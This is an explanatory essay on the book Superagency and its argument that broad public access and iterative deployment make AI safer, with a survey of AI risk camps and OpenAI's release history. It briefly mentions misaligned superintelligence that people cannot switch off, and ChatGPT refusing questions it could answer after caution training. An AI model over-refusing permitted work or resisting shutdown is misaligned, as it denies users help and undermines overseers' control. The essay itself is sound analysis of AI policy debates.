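# Superagency and the case for broad public access to AI as a safety strategy

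## The book, its authors and its central claim

*Superagency: What Could Possibly Go Right with Our AI Future* is a book for general readers about artificial intelligence (AI) and how a society should adopt it. Its authors are Reid Hoffman and Greg Beato, and Authors Equity of New York published it on 28 January 2025. Hoffman co-founded the professional network LinkedIn and has backed AI organisations since 2015; Beato writes about technology and culture. They argue that AI becomes safer and more useful when very large numbers of people use it early and its developers correct it as they learn from that use. They think it is riskier to hold AI back until experts have judged it safe.

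Hoffman and Beato wrote the book for people who have heard mostly bad news about AI. A November 2025 review, also titled *Superagency*, recommends it to anyone torn between excitement and anxiety. On the podcast Keen On America, Beato acknowledged a tension between Hoffman's entrepreneurial optimism and his own more measured, journalistic outlook, especially over how much the big technology companies deserve trust. But Hoffman wrote the introduction in the first person and has made most of the public statements of the argument.

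The book has eleven chapters and 259 pages. "Humanity Has Entered the Chat" and "Big Knowledge" cover the arrival of public chatbots and the older fear that computers full of personal data will be used to control people. "What Could Possibly Go Right?" raises, among other things, the possibility that AI could make people more patient and emotionally generous, or "superhumane", the authors' word as quoted by Thrive Global. "The Triumph of the Private Commons" defends the exchange of personal data for useful services from companies. The safety argument itself is in "Testing, Testing, 1, 2, ∞" and "Innovation Is Safety". "Informational GPS" likens AI to satellite navigation, and "Law Is Code" discusses rules that machines enforce directly. The remaining chapters are "Networked Autonomy", "The United States of A(I)merica" and "You Can Get There From Here". The book uses historical scenes throughout.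 In one, modern travellers comfortably cover the route that nearly destroyed the Donner party of American pioneers. In another, an imaginary England in which the machine-breaking Luddites won falls behind its neighbours.

### Some terms

An AI *model* is a program whose behaviour comes mostly from training on data, whereas ordinary software follows rules that a programmer wrote. Training adjusts the model's *parameters*, or *weights*, the many numbers that determine its output. A *large language model* learns from text to produce more text, and a *chatbot* such as OpenAI's ChatGPT lets the public converse with one. Developers then refine the model with *human feedback*. Hoffman explains in a course by the consultancy McKinsey that the model gives two answers and a human judge picks the better one. An *agent* is an AI system that carries out tasks as well as answering questions. *Frontier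 models* are the most capable models at a given time.

*Misalignment* means that an AI system pursues aims its makers and users did not intend. *Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) has no settled definition. In *What Could Possibly Go Right with Our AI Future?* (2025), a public Council on Foreign Relations conversation held two days after the book's publication, Hoffman described it roughly as an agent that performs a wide variety of tasks at a human level and completes them on its own. *Superintelligence* would go well beyond human ability. An *existential risk* is a risk that humanity goes extinct or permanently loses control over its future. In *pre-release testing*, a developer or outside evaluator looks for faults in a model before the public can use it. In *red-teaming*, testers act as attackers. A *benchmark* is a standard set of tasks for comparing models.

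*Broad access* means that the general public can use a capable AI system, usually as a service its maker can still change or withdraw. *Restricted release* gives a model only to selected users, such as organisations that defend software. *Open weights* are a model's trained parameters, published for anyone to copy, and the developer cannot later recall or correct the copies. Hoffman argues for broad access through a service that its maker still controls. He is wary of open weights, although he sat on the board of Mozilla, an open-source software organisation, for eleven years. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that anyone can inspect open-source code and improve its safety, whereas published weights give outsiders little to analyse and let them modify a model to give advice on making anthrax.

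### Agency and superagency

Hoffman and Beato use *agency* to mean a person's capacity to make choices, act on them and so influence their own life. Hoffman chose the word because it seemed to him to connect the common fears about AI. He told Fortune (2025) that killer robots, lost jobs and lost privacy are all worries about human agency.

Superagency is what happens when millions of people gain a powerful technology at once and benefit from each other's use as well as their own. The usual example is the car, which lets its owner travel further. When other people have cars too, a friend can come to visit, as Hoffman told Fast Company Middle East, and a doctor can drive to a sick, housebound grandparent, who benefits without owning a car.

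Hoffman's favourite illustration for AI is a medical assistant on every smartphone. In Marketplace's *“Superagency” explores how AI can enhance human potential to new heights* (2025), he said that existing technology could already provide one, available at eleven at night to someone without health insurance. This example shows the individual benefit better than the shared one. A more modest example in the *Superagency* review fits the definition more closely, because a writer who uses AI to make a post clearer also helps everyone who reads it.

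*Superagency* therefore defines the benefit to include wide distribution. A technology that only a few hundred people use may give them great power, but it gives nobody superagency. The car example leaves out the traffic and collisions that other people's cars bring along with the doctor's visit. Whether other people's AI will mostly resemble the doctor's visit is a factual question that the definition cannot settle.

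### From old fears to access for billions

Rufus Griscom posted the book's full introduction in *What Could Possibly Go Right?* on publication day, and it appeared again a week later as Hoffman's essay *The Techno-Humanist Compass*. The introduction begins its argument with past fears about new technology. Fifteenth-century critics expected the printing press to spread heresy and misinformation. Later critics feared that the telephone would replace visits in person and that bachelors would save up for a Model T instead of marrying. In 1961 *Time* reported that labour experts believed automation would keep adding to the "permanently unemployed", and by the mid-1960s congressional subcommittees were holding hearings on what mainframe computers might do to privacy and free will. Yet American unemployment was lower when Hoffman and Beato wrote than in 1961, and they judged that personal computers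 and smartphones had increased self-determination.

Hoffman acknowledges the objection that AI is different because it can simulate core parts of human intelligence and may soon act with full autonomy. He answers that the pessimists of 1961 were wrong, and so were the optimists who expected flying cars. Those errors are as much a reason to distrust confident predictions of benefit as of disaster, and they leave open whether AI really is different. The history is also rougher than the short version suggests. Hoffman himself told the Council on Foreign Relations that nearly a century of religious war followed the printing press, and that the transition to AI is the risk that most worries him. He told Marketplace that when he asked AI agents to criticise his draft as a historian of technology would, most of their criticism was that he had oversimplified the steam engine. He thought this was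 fair enough in a book that gives the subject four pages where a historian would take four hundred.

Hoffman then argues against bans. People form groups that compete with each other, including companies, countries and even factions among allies. Anyone who wants to ban or contain a technology has to get the other groups to hold back too, which is hard within one nation and harder across the world. Hoffman adds that coordination becomes harder as the technology becomes more powerful, presumably because whoever breaks the ban stands to gain more. He concludes that you can't get the future you want "simply by prohibiting the future you don't want".

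The word "simply" matters because elsewhere in the introduction Hoffman writes that prohibition or constraint *alone* is never enough, which leaves room for some constraint. At its strongest, the argument shows that a worldwide ban would be very hard to keep, but not that a slower pace in the leading country, or a duty to test before release, would achieve nothing. Hoffman himself thinks American export controls on AI chips slow China down without stopping it, and people who want more time for safety work would count a delay as a success.

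If bans will not hold, something else has to prevent the worst outcomes, and Hoffman's answer is a better future which "by its existence, makes significantly worse outcomes harder to achieve". His clearest example is pandemics. He told Marketplace that only AI could detect a disease much deadlier than COVID-19, analyse it and produce vaccines in time. A world with that capacity is harder to devastate with a virus, wherever the virus came from. The equivalent protection against a misaligned AI system is less obvious, since the more capable AI that is supposed to protect people might be misaligned too.

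Hoffman argues that everybody should take part in this building because no one can know where it will lead. In his view, experts and regulators cannot design the future in detail, so society has to discover it by trying things. "First and foremost," that means equitable, hands-on access for billions of people, who experiment with AI in ways they choose. He also told Every that concentrating AI in a few hands wastes talent, besides being unfair. He expects some unevenness in how access spreads, but told an audience at Knowledge at Wharton that much of it will come naturally, as it did with smartphones. Bill Gates and an Uber driver, he noted, carry the same device.

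Public access is supposed to make AI safer by making it possible to correct course along the way; access alone does not make it safer. *Superagency* uses OpenAI's term *iterative deployment* for this process, in which developers release successive versions of an AI system to the public and correct each one based on how people use it. This works only if mistakes show up in use while they are still small enough to fix. Printing presses and telephones met that condition well enough, but whether AI does is the most disputed part of the argument.

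### The techno-humanist compass

Hoffman and Beato propose to guide corrections with a *techno-humanist compass*, which points towards technologies that broadly increase individual and collective agency. Unlike a blueprint, which would fix the destination in advance, a compass lets travellers reorient themselves as they go. The "techno" half reflects Hoffman's view that people have always made tools and been changed by them, so that humanity is *Homo techne* at least as much as *Homo sapiens*. He offers the compass partly as an answer to the charge of technological determinism, the belief that technology follows its own course whatever people choose. That answer is a little hard to reconcile with his statement, in the same pages, that if a technology can be created, humans will create it.

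The compass is harder to apply in cases like the book's example of a car that measures its driver's blood alcohol and locks out drunk drivers. *AI Optimism, Agency and the Social Contract* (2026), a blog essay by a reader who broadly supports the book's view of technology, asks whether this is utopian or dystopian. People now choose to obey most laws and sometimes choose not to, and the essayist counts that choice as agency. The car takes the choice away from the drunk driver but makes travel safer for everyone else on the road, which is also a kind of agency. The phrase "individual and collective agency" covers both but gives no rule for which should yield when they conflict.

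### Permission and precaution

Two older rules for new technology form the background to the book's argument. Under the *precautionary principle*, regulators hold a technology back until its makers show that it is acceptably safe. Under *permissionless innovation*, anyone may launch a new product without prior approval, and regulation follows once harms appear. Adam Thierer argues in *Permissionless Innovation* that precaution leaves people with fewer services, lower quality, higher prices and slower growth. Hoffman and Beato also lean toward permissionless innovation, but they put more weight on what regulators can learn from watching a product in use.

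When Marketplace asked Hoffman what was wrong with precaution, he replied that a person who demanded zero chance of a mishap would never drive to the supermarket. This objection is weak, because acceptable safety does not mean zero risk. His better objection was that holding AI back has its own dangers. If AI is the only defence against the next great pandemic, a precaution against killer robots raises the risk of dying from disease, and consistent caution would have to count both risks. Whether to wait then depends on how likely each risk is, and Hoffman treats killer robots arising by accident as a very remote possibility. Someone who thinks misaligned AI is fairly likely could accept the rest of his reasoning and still want to wait.

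Hoffman accepts some rules made in advance. He wants governments to act early against catastrophic misuse by rogue states, terrorists and criminals, and to handle most other worries through monitoring and dialogue. He praised President Biden's executive order on AI, which asked the developers of the largest models to have safety teams, do red-teaming and be ready to show the government their results. President Trump repealed it on his first day in office, eight days before the book came out. Hoffman told the Council on Foreign Relations that the vast majority of the companies would continue these practices anyway.

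### Hoffman's interests

Hoffman has a financial and reputational stake in the industry whose products he wants billions of people to use, and he lists most of his ties to it in the introduction. He donated to OpenAI when it began as a nonprofit in 2015, led the first investment round in its for-profit arm in 2019, and sat on its board from 2019 to early 2023. He joined Microsoft's board in 2017, after Microsoft bought LinkedIn. In 2022 he co-founded Inflection AI, which makes a chatbot called Pi, with Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI lab DeepMind. He has backed other AI companies through the venture capital firm Greylock. The day before the book appeared, he launched Manas AI, which he founded with the physician Siddhartha Mukherjee to find cancer drugs with AI.

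*Reid Hoffman says SpaceX ‘isn’t an AI company’* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that by the summer of 2026 Hoffman was an investor in both OpenAI and its rival Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models. Microsoft's *Form 8-K* (2026) records that he told the company on 2 June that he would not stand for re-election to its board, and that the decision was not due to any disagreement with management. He remains a director until the shareholders' meeting, which Microsoft's *Annual Meeting* notice sets for 8 December 2026. He explained that he would rather be a founder than a governance person, and that he is going all in on Manas AI. In September he also became an advisory partner at Mosaic Ventures. *Reid Hoffman joins Mosaic Ventures as an advisory partner* (Dina, 2026) reports that he will provide European AI founders with talent, connections and capital.

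Hoffman expects readers to object that his optimism is hype and his idealism a way of earning a return. He replies that he invests because he believes AI can do people great good, that his involvement has let him see the progress at first hand, and that anyone who wants the technology to succeed has reason to stay alert to its dangers. This is a fair answer to a charge of bad faith, but a weaker one to the worry that sincere people with large stakes read the evidence in their own favour. Hoffman makes much the same point earlier in the introduction, where he writes that groups are usually adept at "rationalizing self-interest in the name of the greater good".

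## Doomers, gloomers, zoomers and bloomers

Hoffman and Beato know that many readers will start out less hopeful than they are. Early in the book, they sort opinion about AI into four "key constituencies" and place themselves in one. The fears and hopes in this table come from the book, and most of the policies come from *Synthetic Intelligence*, a reader's notes on it.

| Camp | What it fears or hopes for | Policy it favours |
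|---|---|---|
| Doomers | In the worst case, misaligned superintelligent AI destroys humanity | Pause or ban development |
| Gloomers | Job losses, disinformation and bias are the real, near-term risks, and talk of extinction distracts from them | Strict regulation, including prohibitions |
| Zoomers | The gains from AI will greatly exceed its risks | Full autonomy for developers |
| Bloomers | AI can speed up human progress if people develop it with care | Early access for the public, iterative deployment and some regulation |

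Doomers and gloomers are opponents in this version, since gloomers think doomers distract from harm that is already happening. The definition of bloomers is unusual because it includes the book's own thesis about early public access, emphasizing users with many different values and intentions. Someone just as hopeful about AI who would prefer thorough testing before public release has no obvious camp.

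### The changing gloomer

Descriptions of gloomers vary more than those of the other three groups. Hoffman told the Council on Foreign Relations that gloomers think AI is inevitable, because so many companies and countries are working on it, and that it will turn out badly. After a talk he gave the same week, Knowledge at Wharton reported that gloomers foresee "an inevitable march toward job loss and human displacement". A Bankless summary of Hoffman and Beato says gloomers view the upheaval "with resignation". *Zoomer?*, an Emergent Data newsletter, says they begrudgingly accept it and would merge them with the doomers.

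These gloomers do not sound like campaigners for regulation. The New York Academy of Sciences comes much closer to the book, describing gloomers as sceptics who want stringent controls but do not reject AI outright. Quartz's *LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman on our AI future* describes gloomers as "stocking their bunkers just in case", which better fits the doomers' fear of catastrophe. In the same interview, Hoffman listed job losses among the doomers' worries, although the book attributes that concern to the gloomers.

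The two kinds of gloomer need different answers. A fatalist has given up on steering AI, so the book's call to take part is a reasonable reply. Hoffman and Beato have a much harder task in answering someone who wants to steer AI through licences or bans on particular uses. They have to show that correcting AI after release works better than making rules beforehand.

Descriptions of bloomers also vary a little. Knowledge at Wharton describes them as driving forward "while tapping the brakes", but at the Council on Foreign Relations, Hoffman mostly emphasized speed. He said that society should hurry to build his smartphone medical assistant, and that the suffering in the meantime "is all on us" for not having built it sooner.

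McKinsey's *From doom to zoom in AI* sorts 3,002 American employees into the four camps, based on a survey from October and November 2024, shortly before the book came out. It classes 39% of them as bloomers, 37% as gloomers, 20% as zoomers and only 4% as doomers. The share who reported extensive familiarity with generative AI ranged from 16% of doomers to 67% of zoomers. Using AI may make people keener on it, or keen people may just use it more.

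The share of doomers is tiny in large part because of the survey's wording. McKinsey defines doomers as people who believe that generative AI will not align with human values "regardless of deployment method". Someone who saw a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe, and thought that far too high, could not honestly agree. Gloomers want AI closely monitored and controlled "above all else", while bloomers want developers to proceed iteratively and with a diverse range of inputs. Many people presumably want both. The survey roughly indicates the mood in American workplaces, but it is a poor measure of how many employees worry about disaster.

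### Positions that fit no camp

McKinsey's categories are awkward partly because the original scheme mixes several questions: how large the risk from AI is, how soon it will come, and who should decide what to do about it. Hoffman and Beato define doomers mainly by how large they think the risk is and gloomers by how near they think it is. Zoomers and bloomers differ mostly over how freely developers should act. That question is political as much as technical, and Schneier on Security's *AI Risks* (2023) argues that the whole AI debate is also a contest over power, resources and accountability. Since a person can answer each question separately, there are many more possible positions than camps.

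In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society while people stayed in control of them. They distinguish advances in AI methods, which can be sudden, from the building of products and from the slow process by which organisations learn to use them. Electricity did little for productivity for nearly forty years after Edison's first central generating station, until factory owners redesigned whole factories around it. Narayanan and Kapoor see a similar lag with AI, citing a finding that 40% of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

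They consider superintelligence, as people usually conceive of it, incoherent. In their view, humans are powerful because of their tools, and AI will rarely be much more capable than people who use AI. They call catastrophic misalignment a *speculative* risk, meaning that nobody yet knows whether the risk is above zero. They share the gloomers' fears, worrying more about discrimination, inequality, mass surveillance and the concentration of power.

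But their policy differs from the gloomers'. They want *resilience*, which means preparing society to absorb shocks and limit the damage when something goes wrong. That includes early warning systems, reports of harmful incidents, protection for whistleblowers and AI tools for people who defend computer networks. Because they fear concentrated power, they also want powerful AI to be widely available, including through open models. This goes further than Hoffman, who is wary of open weights. They reject *nonproliferation*, their term for policies that limit how many actors can obtain powerful AI, such as requiring a licence to build it.

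Narayanan and Kapoor are still not zoomers. They call regulation versus diffusion "a false tradeoff" and point out that an American law of 2000 helped online commerce by making electronic signatures legally valid. Their views on access resemble those of bloomers, and they share Hoffman's doubts about judging risks in advance. But they expect the economic effects to take decades, a prediction that fits none of the four camps. Hoffman, by contrast, told his Wharton audience that the transformation would be faster than any in history.

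In *VET*, a proposal for classifying opinions about AI, Morris (2026) argues that the evidence already points against slow change. Morris cites new solutions to long-standing mathematical problems, a model that Anthropic withheld because it could find so many critical software flaws, and the rapid spread of AI coding tools. The coding tools are the most direct challenge to Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, which is about adoption. They say it would hold however fast the methods improved, so a mathematical breakthrough alone does not refute it. Most of their policies would still be useful if they were wrong about speed, because they chose policies that would help whatever AI turns out to be. The main exception is open models, which they admit could make a superintelligence harder to control.

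Other people would belong to different camps depending on which AI they had in mind. Griscom, who posted the book's introduction, is excited about what AI may do for health, education and clean energy in the next decade, but has "very serious concerns" about ever more powerful AI in the long term. That is a bloomer's view of today's products and something closer to a doomer's view of their successors. The two views are consistent, because someone can want a chatbot on every phone and also want developers to stop well before they build a machine that nobody can switch off.

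The heads of AI companies show the same mixture. Morris uses essays by OpenAI's Sam Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei as examples of AI hype, yet both men signed a 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Morris adds that some signatories may only have meant that the risk of serious harm was above zero. Even so, it is hard to call someone simply a zoomer or a doomer if they hope for enormous benefits and also take the risk of extinction seriously.

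Morris avoids some of these difficulties by using separate scales for whether people see AI as good or bad, how well they think it works, and how fast they expect it to advance. The scales are especially useful for separating critics whom Hoffman and Beato would all call gloomers. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue in *The AI Con* that AI cannot do what its makers promise, while others expect it to take jobs because it works so well. But Morris has no scale for who should decide. Zoomers and bloomers both think AI is good, powerful and advancing quickly, so the scales would barely distinguish them.

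### The authors in the middle

*Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) describes work by Gilardi and colleagues, who examined news coverage of AI and proposed four narratives: existential risk, effective accelerationism, immediate societal risks and balanced risks. These correspond fairly well to doomers, zoomers, gloomers and bloomers, which suggests that Hoffman and Beato did not simply invent their camps. Morris objects to the name "balanced risk" because it implies that this view is correct.

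The same objection applies more strongly to "bloomer", since Hoffman and Beato are bloomers themselves. Doom and gloom are things people want to escape, and zooming suggests haste, but blooming suggests health. Hoffman says that doomers chose their own name and that he is not insulting them, but this would explain only one of the four labels. He told Quartz that doomers and zoomers are the two "bracketing concerns", with bloomers in between and a bit less extreme than either.

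Whether bloomers are in the middle depends on which views mark the ends. An anonymous PrometheusRoot review of Hoffman and Beato says the scheme conveniently makes them "the reasonable middle", and that bloomers are much closer to zoomers than to anyone else. The reviewer thinks the two camps differ mainly in tone and in how they handle the people affected, and hardly at all over pace. The reviewer is right about pace, as Hoffman's remarks on the medical assistant show, but is less fair on regulation, because Hoffman's support for Biden's executive order and for early action against catastrophic misuse is inconsistent with giving developers full autonomy. The reviewer also complains that the scheme has no camp for people who ask first who will be harmed soonest and most. Gloomers partly fill that gap, but their definition lists kinds of harm and leaves out who suffers them.

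Narayanan and Kapoor raise a more basic objection to the middle position, which is that compromise between the main views of AI is unlikely to work because a defence against one danger can make another worse. Keeping powerful AI in a few hands might help contain a superintelligence, but it would concentrate power, which is the danger they fear most. Open models would spread power but might release something nobody could control. A policy halfway between the two could easily fail against both dangers. Bloomers therefore can't rely on being less extreme than the groups on either side, and need evidence that their approach works.

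The scheme is still useful for introducing newcomers to the AI debate, which people often hear as a quarrel between optimists and pessimists. The four camps distinguish worry about extinction from worry about biased hiring software, and show that people can welcome AI without wanting developers to do whatever they like. The rhyming names are also easy to remember. McKinsey's *Understanding AI sentiments and encouraging experimentation* (2025), a training module, gives employees the survey results and has them consider whether the split looks like their own organisation. That seems a good use of the scheme, because it starts a conversation without anyone having to settle the definitions first. Hoffman told the Wharton audience that he wanted all four camps to join in, since different perspectives lead to better outcomes. Newcomers will do best to treat the names as labels for arguments, and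 to ask anyone who claims one what they think the risk is, when they expect it and who they want in charge.

### The readers Hoffman had in mind

Hoffman and Beato do not give the camps equal attention. In AI News' *Why Reid Hoffman feels optimistic about our AI future*, the interviewer remarked that the parts of the book they had read seemed to answer gloomers more than doomers. Hoffman did not dispute this and said he was writing for two groups. The first ranges from AI sceptics, including gloomers, to people who are curious about AI. The second is technologists, and he wants them to use human agency as a "design lens" when they decide what to build.

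Doomers are in neither group, at least by name. Not naming them makes sense for a general book published in early 2025, when far more readers were worried about their jobs than about superintelligence. As a result, the book is strongest against people who expect ordinary, visible harms, which developers have a fair chance of noticing and correcting. The doomers' main argument, that a sufficiently capable system might leave no chance to correct it, needs a different answer.

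The interview also shows how little may separate a bloomer from a gloomer. The interviewer raised an essay by Ted Chiang, quoted in the book, about companies using AI to cut costs and eliminate jobs. Hoffman said this worried him, though more during the transition than in the long run, and that he expected customer service departments to shrink. He thought companies would probably hire more salespeople, because AI would make each of them more effective, and that AI could help displaced workers learn new skills. A gloomer could accept his forecast for customer service and still want the government to protect those workers before their employers replaced them.

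### Accelerationists and decelerationists

By September 2026 Hoffman was using a simpler division. In *AI for All Americans*, Hoffman (2026) complained that two polarised camps, "the extreme accelerationists and the extreme decelerationists", had dominated too much of the conversation. The accelerationists believe that speed is safety and that whoever builds the most capable systems will set the rules. They admit that the transition will be costly, but Hoffman objects that they rarely offer to pay for it themselves, and that a worker who loses a job in 2027 gets little from a promise of eventual abundance. The decelerationists want all development to stop until people understand what they are building. Hoffman replies that the world would not cooperate, as *Superagency* argued about bans, and that a moratorium by well-intentioned countries would hand power to less accountable ones.

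These are recognisably the zoomers and the doomers. The gloomers no longer have a separate camp, but Hoffman now makes many of their complaints in his case against the accelerationists. He writes that Americans are right to be wary of technology that serves mainly the rich and powerful. He also says people are right to reject a data centre deal that gives a company a thirty-year tax abatement while local ratepayers pay for the new transmission lines. His alternative is a "dual mandate" to bring prosperity to most Americans and keep the United States ahead in AI, while keeping the public safe. He also calls existential risk genuine and welcomes proposals from Amodei and Altman to pace development.

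With only two camps, pace becomes the main question, and people with very different reasons are grouped together. A family worried about its electricity bill may oppose a data centre without having any view on superintelligence, yet Hoffman's decelerationists include both opponents of data centres and people who want a worldwide halt. He does say more clearly than before who should decide, at least for data centres. He writes that the communities that will live beside one for decades should choose whether it gets built, and that their local governments should negotiate the terms in public.

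## How release to the public is supposed to make AI safer

Bloomers trust developers to correct AI after the public has started using it, a method called iterative deployment. In the introduction that Griscom posted, Hoffman and Beato prefer this method to a master plan because it lets developers change "pace, direction, and even strategy" when new evidence calls for it. Iterative deployment can therefore include slowing down, even though Hoffman urges everyone to hurry. OpenAI developed the method over several years, and its reasons for using it changed during that time.

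### GPT-2 and staged release

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. GPT-2 was weak by today's standards. Users typically needed a few tries to get a good passage, and the model sometimes described fires burning under water. But OpenAI feared that people would use it to write misleading news, impersonate others or automate spam, so it withheld the full model and published a much smaller one (*Better language models and their implications*, 2019).

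In May 2019, OpenAI adopted *staged release* for GPT-2, publishing a family of models gradually so that people had time to study each one and discuss its effects before the next came out. The public got a model with 124 million parameters in February, one with 355 million in May, one with 774 million in August and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November. Meanwhile, selected research groups examined the larger models in private.

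Researchers who studied GPT-2 reported some worrying findings. OpenAI's *GPT-2 6-month follow-up* describes a Cornell study in which 72% of one group of readers found GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles, although a person had helped select the GPT-2 samples. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could *fine-tune* GPT-2 (train it further on their own material) to produce propaganda.

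OpenAI released the full model anyway. Its *GPT-2 1.5B release* reports that readers gave the model's writing a credibility score of 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the model already public, and that this small difference made the company more inclined to publish. An earlier model with 355 million parameters had scored 6.07. Comparing each release only with the previous one can make every step look small, even when the steps add up to a large change.

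Withholding GPT-2 could delay its spread for only a limited time. By August OpenAI had talked to more than five groups that had replicated the model, though none had published a full-size copy. Connor Leahy, an independent researcher, announced a replication and planned to release it as a deliberate act of defiance, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. OpenAI still concluded that staged release and research partnerships had both helped it anticipate malicious uses and were worth repeating, MIT Technology Review reported.

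Staged release differed from what Hoffman and Beato recommend because OpenAI was publishing weights and could not fix the copies people had already downloaded. It could still use what it learned from one model to decide about the next.

### ChatGPT and the case for gradual change

OpenAI ran ChatGPT on its own computers, so it could correct the model after the launch on 30 November 2022. In its launch post, OpenAI (2022) called ChatGPT the latest step in its iterative deployment and said that experience with earlier models had already helped to reduce harmful and untruthful answers. The post listed remaining faults, including plausible-sounding nonsense and guessing what an ambiguous question meant. Users could report bad answers through the interface, and a feedback contest offered up to $500 in credits. OpenAI particularly hoped to learn about problems it had not yet noticed.

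The launch also showed how hard it is to control the size of a step. ChatGPT was a fairly modest development of a model OpenAI already had, but it arrived suddenly for everybody else. Willison (2023) quotes a press account of an office betting pool on how many people would try ChatGPT in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, and a million people tried it within five days. Many employees, including some in safety roles, did not realise it had launched.

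A few months later, in February 2023, OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* gave a fuller justification. The company argued that a gradual transition lets people experience AI's benefits and drawbacks for themselves and gives governments time to write rules. Releasing weaker systems first would also mean fewer situations in which humanity has only "one shot to get it right". OpenAI wanted society to work out its preferences while the stakes were still fairly low. It added that the harms of release, such as empowering malicious people or accelerating an unsafe race, could come to outweigh the benefits, and that it would then significantly change its plans.

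By March 2025 OpenAI had turned this into a theory about how AI progresses. *How we think about safety and alignment* explains that the company once expected AGI to arrive in a single leap. If so, developers would learn little about the dangerous system from today's weak ones, and could at best practise by treating the weak ones as if they were dangerous. OpenAI cited its caution over GPT-2 as an example. It now expected a continuous series of increasingly useful systems, each close enough to the next for lessons to carry over, though it warned that such lessons are "not definitive" for future systems or new training methods.

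Miles Brundage, who had worked on the staged release and later led policy research at OpenAI, objected to this account of GPT-2. According to Ijaz in *Former OpenAI Policy Lead Accuses The Company Of Altering Its AI Safety*, Brundage argued that GPT-2 had deserved caution at the time and that releasing it in stages was already iterative deployment. He has a point. OpenAI published a little, looked at what happened and then published more, which is hard to distinguish from the method it later recommended. The feared misuse never showed up, but that does not prove it was foolish to check. Zvi, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, quotes the account's harsher original wording, which called the caution "disproportionate".

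### OpenAI's position in 2026

In *Our principles* (April 2026), Altman called the worry about GPT-2 "misplaced" but said it had led OpenAI to iterative deployment, which he ranked among the most important things the company had figured out. Euronews (2026) reported that, under the new principles, society should understand and integrate each level of AI capability before working out the way forward, and that Altman wants everyone to have access so that power does not end up with a few. This is close to the argument of *Superagency*. But according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles*, Altman also said OpenAI might someday have to trade some user empowerment for resilience.

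By September, OpenAI's chief scientist sounded much less comfortable. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at maximum speed for much longer. He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until labs shared safety standards. On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limits on how capable superintelligence may become relative to people, but insisted that developers should keep building smarter AI. Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that labs would need safeguards in place before each increase in capability.

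In 2023 OpenAI mostly described deployment as the way to learn how to make the next system safe. Its 2026 proposal would require developers to show some of that safety before they take the next step. These positions are compatible because experience with one model can provide evidence about the next, but under the proposal a good record in public use would no longer be enough by itself.

### From use to correction

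People use an AI system in ways its developer did not plan, and some of those uses expose faults, which the developer hears about and corrects. Meanwhile, everyone else learns what the system can do and adjusts.

Developers can correct a newly discovered fault by training the model further or by adding a filter that blocks certain requests and answers. To apply human feedback to ChatGPT, OpenAI trained a second model to predict which answers people would prefer, and used its scores to adjust the chatbot. Developers can repeat this process with examples of the fault. Either approach can cause new problems, so developers have to look for faults in the corrected release too. OpenAI noted at the launch that training ChatGPT to be more cautious also made it refuse questions it could answer correctly.

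No laboratory can reproduce the way society adapts to AI. In Conversations with Tyler's *Reid Hoffman on the Possibilities of AI* (2023), the economist Tyler Cowen asked Hoffman what would replace homework. Hoffman suggested that a teacher could have ChatGPT write ten mediocre essays about Jane Austen, hand them out as D-pluses and tell students to improve them. Teachers had little reason to invent such exercises before their students had chatbots, and then had to invent them in the middle of a school year, after the cheating had begun.

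### How developers hear about faults

In his interview with AI News, Hoffman counted people's decisions to use a product, not to use it, or to use it only in certain ways as feedback. Developers also read complaints online and in the press, and some learn directly from users' data. Competition gives them a reason to pay attention. OpenAI and Anthropic each know that a dissatisfied customer can switch to the other, and Hoffman thinks this steers both towards what people want.

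The interviewer doubted that one person could influence ChatGPT by giving it up over something they disliked, since millions of others would keep using it. Hoffman replied that developers cannot satisfy every objection, just as nobody redesigns the car for someone who thinks it should never exceed 20 miles an hour. He said an objection becomes more likely to change the product as more people make it.

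Public release is a reasonable way for companies to discover popular complaints, but a fault that badly hurts one user in a million may never become one. Cancelled subscriptions are also hard to interpret, because the developer learns that a user left but not whether the reason was privacy, price or boredom. And many people affected by AI, such as those who lose money to a scammer's chatbot, aren't customers and have no subscription to cancel.

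The interviewer then asked about harms that users cannot see. Hoffman said he wrote *Superagency* partly so that people would discuss such concerns. He gave the example of people who hear that AI will take away their agency, then try ChatGPT and don't experience that. He suggested that if very few users experience the loss, that is some evidence against the worry. But people are poor judges of some changes in themselves. A student who gradually stops checking sources may feel more capable while doing so. Detecting that would require comparing users' abilities with those of similar people who don't use AI, which ordinary customer feedback doesn't do.

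### A worked example

Some arithmetic shows why public use can find faults that testers miss. The following numbers are invented. Suppose a chatbot gives dangerously wrong advice in one conversation out of every 100,000, and its developer tries 10,000 realistic conversations before release. If *p* is the chance of the fault in each conversation and *n* is the number of independent tests, the chance of seeing it at least once is

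1 − (1 − *p*)^*n* = 1 − (0.99999)^10,000 ≈ 0.095

or about 9.5%. The developer will probably find nothing and release the chatbot. To have a 95% chance of catching the fault, it would need about 300,000 tests, and its testers would have to recognise the bad advice when they saw it.

Now suppose the public has a million conversations a day. The fault would occur about ten times a day, and almost certainly on the first day. If the developer fixes it after 30 days, about 300 people will have received the bad advice. A safer product would justify that harm if the advice ruined their dinners, but not if it poisoned them.

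The example also shows that a fault can occur without the developer learning of it. If only one affected user in a hundred complains, those 300 cases produce three complaints, which staff have to notice among all the other messages. Suppose they need all three to recognise a pattern. With a launch to 1% of the traffic, it would still take about 300 cases to produce three complaints, so just as many people would be harmed before the discovery. At one case every ten days, that would take more than eight years. The smaller launch reduces harm after the discovery. If the repair takes a week, a full launch adds about 70 cases and the smaller one adds fewer than one. Limited releases are therefore good for containing faults that somebody is already looking for, but slow to reveal rare ones by accident.

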